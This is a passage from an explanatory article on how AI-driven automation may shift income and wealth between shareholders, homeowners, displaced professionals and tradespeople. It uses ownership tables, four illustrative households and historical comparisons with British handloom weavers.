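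Moll, Rachel and Restrepo conclude that automation can account for part of the rise in American income and wealth inequality since 1980, so other causes, such as tax cuts, may also have contributed. They distinguish business capital from safe assets such as government bonds because the returns on the two have moved differently, and a family with its savings in a bank account gets little of the gain.

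### Who owns shares and houses

The table gives approximate figures for 2024 from the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which estimate what each part of the population owns. The shares column leaves out workplace pensions, which spread ownership somewhat more widely.

| Households by wealth | Company shares and mutual funds | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | 14% |
| Next 9% | 37% | 30% |
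| Next 40% | 12% | 44% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 12% |

Houses are the main asset of the middle class, while the rich own most stocks. If households had divided the $10.71 trillion stock gain of the second quarter of 2026 in proportion to the stocks they owned, the top 1 percent would have gained about $4 million per household and the bottom half about $1,600.

Workers' share of income has meanwhile reached a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. The International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year with that share below half since records began in 1929.

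This figure is lower than Citrini's 56 percent for 2024 partly because definitions of the labor share differ. Employee pay leaves out what self-employed people earn, and a plumber who owns a one-person business counts as a business owner even if all their income comes from fixing pipes. Nobody has established how much of the recent fall is due to AI.

### Four households

Suppose AI raises share prices by 40 percent after inflation, while house prices fall 11 percent in cities with many office jobs, as in Citrini's scenario, and stay the same elsewhere. Suppose also that newcomers lower pay in the trades by 6 percent, about what the Norwegian evidence implies for a 10 percent increase in workers.

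- An electrician on the median wage of $63,190 owns a house in a town with few office jobs and has $60,000 of shares in a pension account.
- A displaced product manager used to earn $180,000 and now earns $120,000. She has a $1 million house in San Francisco, an $800,000 mortgage and $180,000 of shares in a retirement account.
- A plumber's helper earns $43,730, rents an apartment and owns no shares.
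- A large shareholder has $10 million in shares and a $2 million house in San Francisco, and doesn't work.

| Household | Change in shares | Change in house value | Change in yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | +$24,000 | none | −$3,800 |
| Displaced product manager | +$72,000 | −$110,000 | −$60,000 |
| Plumber's helper | none | none | −$2,600 |
| Large shareholder | +$4 million | −$220,000 | none |

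The electrician's pension gain covers about six years of lost pay, though the electrician may not be able to withdraw it until retirement. An electrician whose traditional union pension promises a fixed payment would get no such gain. The product manager loses the most, and her mortgage stays the same while her pay and the value of her house fall. The helper has only cheaper goods and perhaps lower rent to offset the pay cut.

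At 3 cents per dollar, the shareholder would spend an extra $120,000 a year. If the shareholder spent 3 percent of that on their house, contractors would receive $3,600, about what one electrician loses.

The result depends on the assumptions. If demand for trade work grew faster than the number of newcomers, both the electrician and the helper would earn more. If competition forced AI companies to sell cheaply, share prices might not rise, and the helper would gain more from lower prices than the shareholder would from profits.

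### Why winners rarely compensate losers

If automation makes a country richer, the winners could in principle pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examine when this works in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*.

In the two-good model with no newcomers to the trades, knowledge workers lose 63 and AI owners gain 83. The owners could compensate them in full and have 20 left, and tradespeople would keep their raise. But if AI replaced the same workers without raising output, full compensation would take everything the owners had gained, and nobody would be better off.

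According to Korinek and Stiglitz, new technology benefits inventors, who earn profits beyond what their innovations cost them, and people who own something that becomes more valuable. A government can tax the second kind of gain with little harm if the supply of what people own is fixed. A tax on land, for instance, doesn't reduce the amount of land, but a heavy tax on inventors might reduce the number of inventions.

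Compensation fails if collecting and paying out the money costs too much, or if governments choose not to do it. People also can't buy insurance against their occupation becoming worthless. Where direct payments are impossible, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest changing the rules that decide who gets the income, for example by shortening patents so that new technology becomes cheap sooner.

British workers asked for compensation and got little. A 1780 booklet proposed a tax on spinning machines, according to Schneider. Handloom weavers petitioned Parliament repeatedly, and a committee took detailed evidence on their poverty in 1835. But fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832, and the law kept workers from bargaining together, as Acemoglu and Johnson point out. In 1819, when perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting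 by force.

Displaced American professionals can vote, and many know how to lobby, so they may get more aid than the weavers did. That aid might not reach a plumber's helper whose pay has fallen because of competition. Someone who has lost a job to software is easy to identify, but it is hard to prove that a helper would have earned $2,600 more without the software.

### How AI differs

Earlier waves of automation displaced spinners, telephone operators and bookkeepers, who rarely provided much of a builder's business. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, the mill owners and landlords who paid for construction grew richer while weavers fell into poverty. After 1980, high earners' incomes rose, and they hired more people to cook and clean for them. In both cases, the people who paid for other people's work mostly kept their incomes, so neither case shows what happens when those people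 lose their incomes.

AI can do more of the work of well-paid people, such as financial analysts and marketing managers. If it shifts demand toward manual work, as Liu and colleagues expect, it could narrow the pay gap between lawyers and plumbers, which earlier waves of automation tended to widen.

A fall in high earners' salaries would not necessarily make the country more equal, because high earners also own more shares, and some would recover part of the loss through their investments. A law firm partner who is close to retirement and has $3 million in the stock market might hardly notice AI's effect on legal fees. A 35-year-old associate with a new mortgage and student debt could lose most of the income that would have paid for a house and its repairs over the next 30 years.
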